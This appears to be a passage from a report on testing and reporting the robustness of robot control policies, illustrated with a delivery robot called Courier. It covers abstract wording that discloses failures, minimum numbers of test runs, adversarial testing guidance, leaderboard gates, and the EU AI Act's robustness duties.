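The second sentence has to report a failure because Courier did not withstand the attacks. The fourth does not cover completed deliveries because the proof applies to single decisions, not whole runs. None of the four mentions wet floors, where Courier did worse than on any other probe except "scanner off", because the original sentence was only about noise and delays. If the abstract has room for only one sentence, this would be better: "In simulation, Courier succeeds in 97% of nominal deliveries, 59% on wet floors and 47% against the strongest attacker trained against it."

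### Where published guidance disagrees

Published guides differ most on how many runs are enough. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting conditions, alternating between policies within one session, hiding from the scorer which policy is running, and publishing counts rather than percentages alone, but they set no minimum number of runs. In one of their examples, one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17, and their analysis gives an 11% chance that the second is actually better.

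Abuelsamen approves of the procedure but adds minimum numbers. These are the main ones for tests on real robots:

| Purpose | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Estimate one success rate to within about 10 points | 100 runs |
| Detect a 20-point difference between two policies | 57 matched pairs |
| Rank perturbations by how much they hurt | 40 runs per perturbation |
| Claim that a particular perturbation hurts | 101 runs with it and 101 without |
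| Estimate success on new objects to within 10 points | 93 objects |

The figure of 57 pairs depends on assuming that the two policies disagree in 30% of situations. Abuelsamen had to guess this rate because papers do not report it. Nobody has yet run the full protocol.

Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. That total covers nominal success and new objects, but not perturbations. To claim that each of eight perturbations hurts performance, the testers would need 909 runs per policy, adding about 30 hours for two policies even on a single task. A simulator makes this many runs practical, and sequential tests can reduce the number needed when the differences are large. A laboratory with one robot may have to test fewer perturbations or report some results only as a ranking.

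The guide by Carlini and colleagues is mainly about adversaries, which the robotics guides cover only briefly. Carlini and colleagues require a precise statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker should normally know how the defence works. If an attack breaks the policy only by exceeding the stated budget, the result may be useful but does not refute the claim. The tester should check that more effort no longer helps the attack, for example by doubling the number of steps in its search. The guide sets no minimum number of attackers. Testing against attackers can take far more work than any other part of a report, as the 2,328 attackers in the evaluation by Andam and colleagues show.

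The guides also differ on what a checklist is for. Carlini and colleagues give a long one but warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. Wang and colleagues use theirs to decide which scores may enter a ranking. Testers must use a published checkpoint, keep the official tasks, success rules and number of trials, disclose any changes to the software, and save the logs.

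These rules keep the two policies with the highest nominal scores, 98.10% and 97.92%, out of the ranking. Wang and colleagues still print their scores, labelled "pending verification" and "near-reproduction". A gate works well here because an outsider can check whether two teams used the same rules, but it would work badly for deciding whether an attacker tried hard enough, which takes judgement. The gate's main drawback is the record-keeping, though it also excludes some interesting scores from the ranking.

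Wang and colleagues report nominal success, robustness, response to reworded instructions and running costs separately rather than combining them into a single score. Across their six policies, the rank correlation between nominal success and robustness was −0.37. Six policies are too few to establish a real negative relationship, but an overall score could hide this disagreement between the two measures. Even two tests of reworded instructions ranked the policies differently, with a correlation of 0.60.

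Ma and colleagues allow a combined score, with weights that reflect the user's priorities. They withhold it when a measurement is missing, so their own study gives no overall ranking. A buyer with known priorities may find such a score useful if the separate results and the weights appear beside it. A weighted score is a poor guide for a safety decision because low running costs could offset a high collision rate.

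### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make reporting robustness a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the organisations that develop them or sell them under their own name. Two articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal directly with robustness.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail. They must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

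Article 13 extends that declaration to robustness. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If Courier were a high-risk system, its provider would find it hard to justify leaving wet floors out of the instructions, since tests had shown a success rate of 59% on them. Neither article sets a minimum success rate or prescribes a particular test.

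A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU already regulates under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

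Harmonised standards are meant to turn the general wording into specific requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one had appeared, and it covered quality management. Until a robustness standard appears, providers have to decide for themselves which probes and budgets to use and how to defend the choice.

Many robots may fall outside these articles for now. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a commentary critical of the amendment, Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain that it removed machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk rules that apply directly. Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would explain why. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the separate Machinery Regulation. A delivery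 robot is also a machine, so its maker may have to wait for those safeguards to learn exactly what it must declare.
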